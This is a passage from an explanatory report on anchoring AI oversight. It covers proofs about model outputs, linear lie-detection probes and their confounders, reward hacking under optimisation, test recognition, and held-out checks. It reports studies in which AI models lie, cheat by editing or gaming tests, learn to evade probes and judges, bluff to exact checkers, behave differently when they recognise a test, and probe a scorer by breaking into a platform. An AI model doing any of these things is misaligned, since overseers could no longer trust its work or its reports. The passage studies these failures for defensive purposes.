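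Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) adds that he is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. Readers must judge those by reading the model's work, which few people are qualified to do. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified.

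OpenAI had set a higher standard in August, when it announced ten results in mathematics and computer science. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten came with complete Lean proofs. Fuller formalisation would have made the October release much easier to check. However, the two groups of October results aren't a controlled comparison, because results that are easy to formalise may contain fewer errors to begin with.

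Formalisation also leaves experts to judge whether a result is new and worth having, and to confirm that each formal statement expresses the problem the manuscript claims to solve.

### What anyone can prove about a neural network

The proofs so far concern a model's output. A company might prefer a proof about the model itself, which would cover all its future work. Researchers can produce such proofs for small networks when the property being proved is a precise relation between inputs and outputs.

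In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved properties of an experimental system that advises aircraft on how to avoid collisions, using 45 networks of 300 artificial neurons each. Their program, Reluplex, proved, for example, that one of a network's output scores stays within a limit whenever the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Each neuron outputs its input or zero, whichever is larger. Once it is fixed which neurons output zero, the network reduces to linear equations. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, so the program has to rule out most of them without examining each one. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

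Other tools prove that a network will give a particular image the same label as long as any changes to its pixels stay within a small limit. Each proof covers only that image and its near neighbours. Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that these proofs, too, can fail on real computers, because they assume exact arithmetic and computers round numbers. Gross and colleagues (2024) went beyond single inputs. They proved lower bounds on how accurately small transformers pick the largest of a few numbers overall. Transformers are the type of network behind language models.

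Leading language models are vastly larger, but size is only one obstacle. Nobody has a formula that separates honest answers from deceptive ones, or harmful advice from useful advice, so even an unlimited prover would have no theorem to prove. Researchers could prove that a model never outputs a certain string of characters, but the model could still give the same harmful advice in many other words. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that no algorithm can certify a general self-modifying system, which would be an obstacle even for properties that people can define.

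For software, proving properties of the output avoids much of this problem. If a patch comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets a sound specification, the company can rely on the patch for whatever the specification covers, without knowing whether the coding model is honest. The Lean FRO already works this way in Hex, a family of algebra libraries. People write the specifications, and AI agents write the code and the proofs.

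## Can probes of a model's internals anchor the chain?

Nothing about deception can be proved without an exact formula for it, but a computer might learn an approximate one from examples. A probe applies such a formula to the model's activations, so it could flag possible deception even if the patch and the model's report on it look fine. It would help most in judging whether the coding model introduced a fault on purpose, since tests and outcomes provide little evidence of intent.

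### How a linear probe works

A linear probe turns the activations at one layer of the model into a single score:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The probe flags a case if the score is above a chosen threshold.

In a real model, h has thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose engineers have examined four patches and recorded the model's activations for each.

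| Patch | Activations (h) | Engineers' label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | Faulty | 3.5 |
| B | (2, 3) | Faulty | 1.5 |
| C | (1, 2) | Sound | −1.5 |
| D | (1, 0) | Sound | −3.5 |

The simplest way to find w is to subtract the average of the sound patches, (1, 1), from the average of the faulty ones, (3, 2), which gives w = (2, 1). Setting b to −5.5 makes the point halfway between the two averages score zero. A new patch with activations (3, 1) then scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 − 5.5 = 1.5, so a threshold of zero flags it. Many studies instead use logistic regression, which converts scores to probabilities and adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

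Once the engineers have fixed w and b, the probe resembles a test. The same activations always give the same score, and anyone who has the activations can repeat the calculation. A reassuring comment in the code affects the score only if it shifts the activations along w.

The engineers made their judgements before the probe was put to use. They decided which patches were faulty. They also chose the threshold, and at 2 the probe would miss patch B, while at −2 it would flag patch C. They named the result a fault detector, although the arithmetic shows only that w separates these four patches. Suppose they got the faulty patches by telling the model to plant bugs, and the first activation reflects that instruction while only the second reflects the fault. An accidental fault might then give (1, 3), which scores −0.5 and passes. A sound patch written under some other odd instruction might give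 (4, 0), which scores 2.5 and is flagged.

### From prompted lies to trained ones

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes of this kind in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). One probe learned to tell whether a model processing true scientific facts had been instructed to be honest or dishonest. The researchers reported that probes could catch at least 96% of deceptive answers while flagging 1% of ordinary ones.

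Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found that the code didn't match the described method. The method averages the scores within each answer, then sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary answers exceed it. The code instead set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens (words or parts of words), pooled across all the answers. Correcting the threshold, without changing the probe's weights, lowered the detection rate on a set of role-playing scenarios from 96% to 73.2%.

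Cooney and colleagues then tested this probe on 31 open-weight models. They prompted each model to lie about trivia questions that it had answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.84, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies the probe caught and the share of honest answers it passed. All four detectors in the study tended to do better on more capable models.

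A model that hides something because of its training is closer to what overseers fear than one prompted to lie. The researchers fine-tuned 13 such models. One treated every user as a woman, choosing feminine forms when it translated into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. The same kind of probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.52 on these models. The balanced accuracy of a new probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65.

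The threshold explains part of the first probe's collapse. The chance that it scored a random lie above a random honest answer fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. Its scores still helped distinguish lies from honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary conversation no longer separated the two well. The kind of lie mattered too, because the first probe also did badly when the researchers merely prompted a model to keep the gender secret. The "Did you lie?" probe did well on that version, so fine-tuning seems to have weakened that probe.

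The best detector on the trained models was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read each model's written reasoning as well as its answer and scored 0.82. The comparison favors the judge because the researchers had kept only the cases in which the hidden belief was visible in that reasoning.

### What else a direction can track

A probe that works on its own test set may be detecting something that merely accompanies lying in that set. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) looked for such confounders by having three models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as characters who gave false answers, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician.

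Most earlier probes separated true answers from false ones fairly well. But every true answer followed the assistant prompt and every false one followed a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore put both answers after the character prompt and scored them again.

Another test paired true answers that broke an instruction in the prompt with false answers that followed it. The prompt asked for 7 + 6, with the answer in square brackets. The true answer was written as (13) and the false one as [11]. For Llama 3.3 70B, the table gives the chance that a probe rated a random true answer as more truthful than a random false one.

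| Examples used to train the probe | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character prompt | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
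| Simple facts, some of them contradicting instructions | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The fourth probe looks dependable in every column except the last, where it rated the false answer as more truthful 97% of the time. It had apparently learned to detect something close to whether the model was following instructions. Only one earlier probe scored above 0.5 on the last test, and it got another test exactly backwards.

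The last row shows von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data included cases where the prompt ordered the model to answer wrongly, so the true answer and the obedient answer differed. The perfect score in the last column is therefore unsurprising, but the gain on the character answers is evidence that better training data helps. The gain doesn't show that the researchers have found every confounder. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their confounder tests almost perfectly, yet scored 0.17 when both answers followed the character prompt.

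Access to more of the model's internals may not solve this. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained lie detectors on four open-weight models. They varied what the detectors could use, from the text of the reply to the probabilities of its words and then to more and more internal layers. Most of the benefit of internal access came from the first layer added. Adding layers did not always help detect kinds of lies missing from the training data, possibly because more activations give a probe more accidental patterns to learn.

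### Who knows when a model is deceiving?

To test a deception probe, researchers need cases in which they already know whether the model is deceiving. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that nobody has enough such cases. They define strategic deception as trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve some outcome. Whether a model is doing this depends on its beliefs and goals, and a transcript is often consistent with more than one set of them.

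One of their examples is a model that another team trained to summarise loan applications. Training rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. The model may have planned this, or it may have acquired a reflex, like an opossum's instinct to play dead. A probe that didn't flag this behaviour would be wrong only if the model had planned it.

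Role-play causes a similar problem. A prompt in the MASK honesty benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent whom the president asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro began its reply, "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight", then assured the president that all was well. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, but a novelist who wrote the same scene wouldn't be lying to anyone. von Klinski and colleagues count a falsehood as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, because the harm to users is the same whether or not the model is playing a role. That definition is reasonable, but researchers had to choose it, because a model's activations can't determine what a probe should count as a lie.

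A prompt can even change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. If Gemini now believes it is Qwen, then "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake, and researchers who label it a lie will penalize a probe that correctly classifies it as honest.

Researchers can instead label cases using the model's written reasoning, which is often explicit. But the test set then contains only deception that appears in that reasoning, and probes are most needed when the model leaves its deception out. Cooney and colleagues point out that this difficulty is general. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already means detecting a lie, so every lie in a test set is one that some other method could catch.

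The labels can be poor even when the idea behind them is clear. Cooney and colleagues had an AI model check a public dataset in which Llama 3.3 70B seemed to give wrong answers under pressure. The checker disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest answers. Researchers can't simply ask the model either. When asked about four hidden behaviours it didn't have, the same Llama model, without special training, confessed on about a fifth of the questions.

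*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) avoids some of the artificiality of lies designed for experiments by testing lie detectors on the false answers that censored models give. Asking the model to classify its own response was a strong baseline, and probes were attractive mainly because they used less compute and ran faster. However, probes are most needed for models that don't classify their own false answers as false when asked.

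### A probe in service

Harmful requests are easier to label than deception, because a person can read the request without working out what the model believes. Probes for harmful requests have also gone furthest in practice. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect attempts to use Google's model in cyberattacks. The work informed probes that now run in user-facing versions of Gemini.

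Existing probes performed poorly on long prompts. The basic version averages the scores of all the tokens, so harmless text can outweigh a short harmful passage. If 50 tokens in a prompt of 10,000 score +4 and the rest score −1, the average is about −0.98, and a probe with a threshold of zero doesn't flag the prompt. A probe that takes the highest score would return +4. Kramár and colleagues built probes that work in this second way, and their best ones performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro acting as judges. The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because the monitored model computes the activations anyway.

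In the most accurate arrangement, the probe cleared requests with very low scores, blocked those with very high scores, and left the rest to a judge. With Gemini 2.5 Flash judging about 8% of requests, the error rate was lower than with either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. So the chain stops at the probe for most requests but continues to a judge where the probe is least informative. The researchers say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Developers who train a model against a probe face a similar danger, because the model may adapt to the probe.

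### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

In another approach, researchers record when a neuron fires, describe what it responds to, and score the description by how well it predicts new recordings. This avoids asking people what the model believes. In 2024, Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, trained a small model to write such descriptions.

Suppose a neuron's activations on the words "The refund was $40 short" are 0, 9, 1, 0 and 0. Someone who reads the description "words about refunds" might predict 0, 10, 0, 0 and 0, while someone who reads "words about money" might predict 0, 10, 0, 10 and 0. The first prediction has a correlation of 0.99 with the actual activations and the second 0.58, so the first description scores higher without anyone having to judge which one sounds better.

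This method still relies on a kind of judge, because a language model reads the description and makes the predictions. The model that writes descriptions could therefore raise its scores by choosing wording that suits the particular model making the predictions. Transluce's researchers think this probably happens to some extent, although in spot checks the higher-scoring descriptions did look better to people. The method is better than asking a model whether an explanation is good, because the predictions have to match numbers that the predicting model can't change.

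The method helps less with deception. To predict the activations of a neuron described as "active when the model is deceiving", the reader has to decide which passages are deceptive, which is the labelling problem again. A good score also shows only that the description predicts when the neuron fires. The model might not use the neuron for anything.

### Changing the activations

Intervention tests address that gap. If a direction in the model's activations encodes that a patch is faulty, and the model uses it, then changing the activations along that direction should change the model's behavior.

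In the two-number example, the new patch had activations (3, 1) and a score of 1.5. Changing the activations to (2.4, 0.7) lowers the score to zero, the average for the four training patches, and leaves the component perpendicular to w unchanged. The engineers would then let the model continue from the changed activations and check whether its verdict on the patch changed.

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on DeepSeek-14B, a model that writes out its reasoning. The model analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. The researchers then used probes on its activations, recorded as it reread its own reasoning, to detect whether that reasoning included steps such as identifying a vulnerability or tracing how data moved through the program. The probes did well, ranking a case with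 the step above one without it 84% to 98% of the time.

But classifiers that saw only the text did about as well, so the probes may only have picked up what the model was reading. The intervention gave better evidence. Flattening the activations along the direction for "identifies a vulnerability" changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases. Flattening them along random directions changed it in 5 to 11 cases, which means that much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all. The intervention also removed the step of identifying a vulnerability in 13 of the 27 cases that had contained it. The statistical evidence was borderline for the verdicts (p = 0.051) and a little stronger for the step (p = 0.034).

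The same study tested whether a jury of three OpenAI models could tell good analyses from bad ones. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. It matched the human label on 42% of DeepSeek-14B's analyses, whereas calling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. In one case, the model claimed that null characters inside a text would make a program underestimate the text's length and overflow its memory. The jury accepted this claim, but two human reviewers rejected it because the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same null character.

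The oversight failed even though the activations contained information about the reasoning. A better probe of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the probes detected whether a step was present, while the jury had to decide whether the analysis was right. For example, a model can clearly represent that it has identified a vulnerability when none exists.

In a second case study, the model often switched to a wrong answer when the prompt claimed that an expert endorsed it. A monitor classified all 22 test cases correctly, though checking the final answer alone would have done as well. Li and colleagues then looked for the part of the network that caused the switch. They copied activations from a run without the claim into a run with it, and measured how far the correct answer recovered. For example, if the correct answer leads the wrong one by 4 without the claim and trails it by 2 with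 the claim, a copy that restores a lead of 1 has recovered half of the difference. None of seven such tests established a compact mechanism. The influence may be spread across the network, or the tests may have been too weak to find a compact mechanism. Either way, the company could detect the behaviour without knowing what caused it.

### From a reading to a verdict

By itself, a probe can support a claim about a measurement, for example that this patch's activations lie further along w than those of 99% of ordinary patches. Testing the probe on cases with known answers can give an error rate for patches of the same kind, and intervening on the direction can show that it affects what the model does. The claim that the model is lying also assumes that w tracks lying in this new case, which somebody has to judge from how the researchers made the labels and which confounders they ruled out.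 A low probe score does not show that the model is honest.

This judgement is harder to inspect than the one behind a test, because a reader can't interpret a probe's thousands of weights. An engineer can check the labelled examples instead, but that helps only if people can tell which labels are correct.

A probe's alarms need interpreting as well. Suppose the coding model writes 100,000 reports on its own work and lies in 100 of them. A probe that catches 73% of lies and flags 1% of honest reports will raise 1,072 alarms, of which 73 are real. More than nine in ten alarms are false, so the company can't treat an alarm as proof. Engineers can check a flagged report about double charges by running the payment test, but they have no test for whether the model meant to deceive them, so a person or another model has to read the report and decide. The probe still reduces the reading from 100,000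 reports to about 1,100, though it misses 27 lies.

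## Do anchors survive being optimised against?

A probe that catches 73% of lies may catch far fewer once a company starts rewarding its coding model for low probe scores. The model could earn the reward by lying less, but also by telling the kinds of lie that the probe misses. An anchor comes under optimisation pressure whenever training or selection rewards a system for a favourable reading, and its error rate beforehand can be a poor guide to its error rate afterwards.

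### How selection concentrates errors

Selection can undermine an anchor even without training. Suppose the coding model makes 10,000 attempts at a hard bug, and the company keeps the patches that pass its test. Only 1% of the attempts are correct, and the test wrongly passes 1% of the others. All 100 correct patches pass, but so do 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones. About half of the patches the company keeps are therefore wrong, even though the test gave the right result on 99% of the attempts.

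The same test would work well on an easier bug. If half of the attempts were correct, 5,000 correct patches and 50 wrong ones would pass, so only about 1% of the passes would be wrong. If only one attempt in 1,000 were correct, about ten wrong patches would pass for every correct one. The test is therefore least informative on tasks at the limit of the model's ability.

Reinforcement learning adds to the problem, because it repeatedly adjusts a model to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. If the test sets the reward, training reinforces wrong patches that pass as strongly as it reinforces correct ones. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) tracks this effect when a program computes the reward. When half of the passing outputs were wrong at the start, as in the example, the pass rate rose throughout training while the share of correct outputs fell, a pattern researchers call reward hacking.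 When 30% were wrong, the share of correct outputs fell only later in training. When 10% were wrong, both measures rose for as long as the experiment ran.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

A proxy is a measure that stands in for what somebody really wants. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal account of when optimising one can backfire. They call a system's way of behaving a policy, and compare policies by their average scores. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, A and B, such that:

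proxy score of A < proxy score of B, but true value of A > true value of B

If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the proxy score can never lower the true value.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which its owner values equally. If the reward counts only the attic, the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, a higher score can't leave the owner worse off, because it requires at least one more clean room and the only room the robot could neglect in exchange is the kitchen.

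That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing. Its average score is 0.5, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0. But the owner gets half a clean room on average from the first policy and a whole one from the second.

Skalse and colleagues prove that randomness almost always has this effect. We can rescale the proxy and the true value so that the best policy scores 1 on both and the worst scores 0. (If no policy is best on both, the proxy is already hackable.) Suppose a policy then scores 0.7 on the proxy but has a true value of 0.5. A mixed policy that follows the best policy with 60% probability and the worst with 40% averages 0.6 on both measures, so it has a lower proxy score but a higher true value. Such reversals are impossible only if each policy's two scores are equal, which means the proxy is the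 true value on another scale. A proxy that gives every policy the same score is also unhackable, but it is useless.

This result is less serious than it sounds. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition of hackability "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues themselves describe it as arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if training might never reach the reversals that make it so. If the company only chooses from a fixed list of finished models, a useful unhackable proxy always exists, although someone still has to find it. The theorem does show that being a good approximation isn't enough to make an anchor safe to optimise. Experiments are needed to find out how badly a particular anchor fails.

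### Passing tests without doing the task

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often coding models cheat on tests. They altered the tests for existing problems to contradict the written instructions, for example by expecting a function to return 3 where the instructions implied 2. They told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant the model had cheated. GPT-5 passed 76% of the altered problems based on SWE-bench, but only 2.9% of those based on LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming puzzles.

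The cheating rate also depended a lot on the set-up. On another version of the puzzles, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% when the prompt told it to stop and report flawed tests instead of working around them. On another version of the SWE-bench problems, letting GPT-5 ask for human help and quit reduced its rate from 54% to 9%. The same option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate by much less. All these models date from 2025, and the results are better evidence of how easily a test can stop measuring what it was meant to measure than of how often current models cheat.

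The tests in *ImpossibleBench* were deliberately wrong. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used sound tests and measured how much they overstated the quality of the code. Coding agents built 30 pieces of software, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see and run tests of individual features, but hidden tests combined those features. For a database, the visible tests might join two tables and group rows separately, while a hidden test would do both in one query.

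The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did far worse on the hidden ones. The coding agent Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones. The gap tended to grow with the size of the program, and giving agents more rounds to improve their code didn't reliably close it. In one case, a 2,900-line "compiler" was actually a table of memorised test inputs.

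Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but some of it is probably ordinary failure, since making features work together is harder than building each one. The weaker models had larger gaps, which fits this explanation. In *ImpossibleBench*, whose tasks had no honest solution, more capable models generally cheated more. Greater skill may reduce a model's need to cheat while making it better at cheating. For a company deciding whether to accept the code, a full set of passes is misleading whether the agent gamed the tests or built features that don't work together.

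Models may also investigate the scoring itself. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in August 2026 that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

### When a detector's reading enters the reward

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied what happens when a probe for lies helps set the reward. They simulated human raters who prefer a convincing lie to the truth. A lie the probe missed was worth 2 points, a truthful answer 1, and a lie it caught −1.

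When the model generated its own answers and learned from their scores, probes that caught less than about 70% of lies led to models that lied in over 85% of their answers. These models learned to tell lies that the probe missed, each of which earned 2 points. If they had lied at random, a probe that caught 70% of lies would have left them with an average of 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1, or −0.1 points per lie, so honesty should easily have been the better strategy.

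Models trained with a more sensitive probe were more honest. When the probe caught 95% of lies, the trained model lied in 8% of its answers. Penalising the model for moving far from an honest starting version also helped. So did training it on a fixed set of prewritten answers, which kept the lying rate below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave suggest that a model trained this way can't easily discover which lies the probe misses, because it never tries out its own.

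A detector's mistakes do more harm when they follow a pattern that a model can learn. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested this on a small model that could earn full marks on coding problems by overwriting the tests. They penalised the model whenever a probe or an AI judge flagged this behaviour. In most runs the model still learned to cheat, and it became better at avoiding detection. They also made artificial monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct labels, so that the mistakes had no pattern to learn. Artificial monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training.

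Increasing the penalty only partly solves the problem. Weak or infrequent penalties didn't stop the cheating. Stronger ones suppressed it more often but gave the model more reason to evade the monitor. With probes, dropping flagged answers from training instead of penalising them helped. The model's activations then didn't shift to avoid the probe, although the model could still exploit mistakes the probe had made from the start.

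Wong and colleagues also compared four AI judges that were about equally accurate before training. The more capable judges tended to lose less accuracy during training, a difference the initial test hadn't revealed. Training a model against one judge reduced that judge's accuracy by 43%, and it reduced the accuracy of three judges not used in the training by 30% to 34%. A company therefore can't assume that a second judge is still a reliable check just because it wasn't used in training.

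Some failures may be predictable from the kind of mistake an anchor makes. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain why a set of access rules allowed or blocked a request. A program could compute exactly which factors had mattered, so the explanations could be scored exactly. The researchers replaced this exact score with various flawed ones. One gave full marks to any explanation that listed enough factors to settle the decision, even if it also listed irrelevant ones. Trained on that score, the model began listing seven or eight factors, even where three had settled the decision. The flawed score reached 0.94 while the exact score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on the exact score instead raised it to 0.87.

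Other flaws did less harm. Random errors diluted what the model learned, and an AI judge did no damage in this experiment. Before training, the researchers measured how often each flawed score ranked a worse explanation above a better one, and whether it was too generous on average. These measurements, together with a short trial run, predicted the type of failure but did not reliably predict its severity. The payment company could run a similar check on cases with known answers, if those cases include the kinds of bad patch that training would later produce.

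### An exact checker can still reward bluffing

Even an anchor that makes no mistakes can reinforce the wrong behaviour. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) consider a model that has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy" and supplies an input that makes the program fail, a test can confirm the answer. No test can confirm "correct", so they reward that answer without checking it.

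Suppose each answer is worth 1 point, and the inputs that the model supplies for buggy programs work 70% of the time. On a buggy program, an honest answer earns 0.7 points on average, while the bluff "correct" always earns 1. Training will favour the bluff, even though the checker makes no errors. If a working input is worth 2 points, the honest answer earns 1.4 on average and training should favour honesty.

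This comparison predicted most of the results. Bottman and Oblomkov tested it under seven conditions with small models, using logic problems, code and school mathematics. No run ended in near-total bluffing when the honest answer was worth more at the start. Some runs just below the threshold also stayed honest, because the model got better at supplying valid evidence before it stopped trying to. But when that evidence was rewarded too heavily, with the honest answer worth three times as much as the bluff, two coding models called about half of all correct programs buggy.

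### Checking with an anchor or training on it

Bottman and Oblomkov also fitted a probe to a model before training the model on the logic problems. They kept the probe out of the reward, so training didn't reward the model for changing what the probe measured. After the model had learned to bluff, the probe could still read the right answer from its activations, but it hadn't prevented the bluffing. An anchor stays informative for longer if a company uses it only for checking, though it then doesn't improve the model. If the company trains on the anchor to get that improvement, a favourable reading becomes weaker evidence that the model behaves well.

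One compromise is to train on a probe that reads a frozen copy of the model. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to reward Gemma 3 12B for retracting or correcting its false claims. The probes read the original model's activations as it processed the trained model's text. Training could change that text but not how the original model represented it. The complete system made 58% fewer false claims. Only 10 of those 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. The rest depended on the probes flagging claims for correction while the model was in use.

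Another compromise is to use two anchors, as Li, Yuksel and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEvolve*, do for agents that carry out tasks such as reorganising files. An AI model writes a program to check each task, and the system searches for ways of working that score well on that program. Expert-written checkers stay outside the search. The researchers use them for only three purposes:

- to decide which AI-written checkers are good enough to use
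- to identify results that an AI-written checker wrongly accepted, which then prompt a revision
- to measure how well the agents really did.

The AI-written checkers agreed with the expert-written ones on all 141 cases the system had generated to test them, and on 113 of the 122 results that agents later produced. The search still raised the weaker agent's real successes from 6 of the 30 tasks to 18. But the AI-written checkers also accepted three results that the expert-written ones rejected, and without the expert-written checkers, the researchers would have counted those as successes. Revising the AI-written checkers removed all three errors.

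Even here the separation is incomplete, because the first two decisions influence later searches. With enough rounds of revision, the system could also start to exploit gaps in the expert-written checkers. Most companies would not have expert-written checkers, and the researchers acknowledge that these companies would need another way to decide when to revise a checker.

Developers face a similar choice over a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it hides this reasoning from the automated graders that score its models. This removes the direct reward for reasoning that looks good to a grader, so the text should remain more useful to people investigating misconduct. Hiding the reasoning may not protect it completely, however. Wong and colleagues cite research in which penalising suspicious reasoning led models to obscure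 it, and later evidence that grading only the final output may have the same effect.

### Which anchors weaken as models improve?

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), which gives the fuller findings of the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) expert interviews, identifies more than twenty ways oversight could weaken. Written reasoning is currently the most informative signal for monitoring, but future models may do more of their reasoning internally, where people can't read it. Probes and other methods that examine a model's internals could then become more important, but they aren't yet mature enough to make up for the loss. UK AISI adds that developers don't routinely track many of the properties oversight depends on, so some of the decline could go unnoticed.

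A more immediate problem is that models recognise tests and behave differently during them, which Taylor says already threatens the validity of some audits. Suppose the coding model sabotages 1% of its patches when it believes the work is real, but never when it recognises a test. The company gives it 3,000 test tasks, and it recognises 99% of them. Only about 30 tasks then show how it normally behaves, and there is a 74% chance that it sabotages none of them. If so, the company would conclude with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of patches are sabotaged, when the true rate is ten times higher. More tests of the same kind would mostly add false reassurance.

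The experts disagreed about how much can be learned from staged opportunities to misbehave. A model that misbehaves may be showing only how it acts in an artificial setting, and one that behaves well may have recognised the test. Such tests still seem worth running, but a good result becomes weaker evidence as models get better at recognising them.

Other anchors should weaken at different rates. A proof should hold up best, because a kernel applies the same rules however capable the prover is. A stronger prover may still be better at finding bugs in the kernel. The bank's records of double charges remain informative as long as the coding model can't alter them. A probe may stop working if newer models represent lies differently from the models it was trained on. Planted faults are more vulnerable, because they work only while a judge can't tell them from natural ones.

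### Held-out, rotated and combined anchors

Hiding an anchor makes it harder to game. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to almost zero, but it also lowered performance on the unaltered problems because the models could no longer use the tests to find honest mistakes. Letting models read the tests but not edit them restored performance but left other ways to cheat. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes tasks with two scorers. The agent can read one while it works, and the other recalculates the result in an isolated environment, using data the agent can't see. This gives the agent useful feedback without letting it study the final check, but somebody has to build and maintain both scorers.

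Replacing tests regularly limits how much a model can learn about any one of them. But writing new tests can take a lot of work. The benchmark behind VeriEvolve required several hours of expert time for each task and its checker. Scores on old and new tests also aren't directly comparable, which makes it harder to tell whether a model has improved. And replacing tests doesn't fix a mistake the test writers share, such as the false belief about duplicate charges.

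The company could also combine several anchors. If a test and a probe each miss 10% of bad patches, and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%. But training on both rewards the model for producing more of the bad patches that both miss. The company would do better to train on the test and keep the probe for checking, following Cundy and Gleave's advice to use additional monitors that are kept out of training. It should also choose anchors of different kinds, since a model that learns to evade one AI judge may also evade others. Each additional anchor, like an extra judge, also wrongly rejects some good patches.

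Keeping an anchor out of training protects it only until the company starts acting on the results. Suppose a held-back check wrongly passes 10% of bad models, and the company trains a new model whenever one fails. If it produces 20 bad models, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. The company is then selecting for models that pass the check, even though it never trained on it. To avoid this, it could limit the number of attempts or use a fresh check for each one, and it should report the failures alongside the model that passed.

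## Do impossibility theorems show that the regress cannot end?

The failures described so far have practical, if imperfect, remedies. Two single-author preprints from 2026 argue for limits that no amount of care would remove. In June, Gumbau Mezquita used the theory of computation to argue that a chain of AI supervisors can never certify a general system as safe. In October, Mahran derived other limits based on what an evaluator can and can't tell apart. Preprints don't require peer review, so the proofs need checking as well as the conclusions.

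### Rice's theorem

Gumbau Mezquita's argument rests on Rice's 1953 theorem about what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it behaves that way.

Suppose a checker could examine any patch to the payment page and correctly determine whether it will ever charge a customer twice. For any program, we could write a patch that runs the program and then, if it finishes, charges the customer twice. The patch double-charges exactly when the program finishes, so the checker would reveal whether any program eventually finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. If one could, somebody could write a program that runs the algorithm on its own code and does the opposite of the answer, running for ever if the answer is "finishes" and stopping if it is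 "runs for ever".

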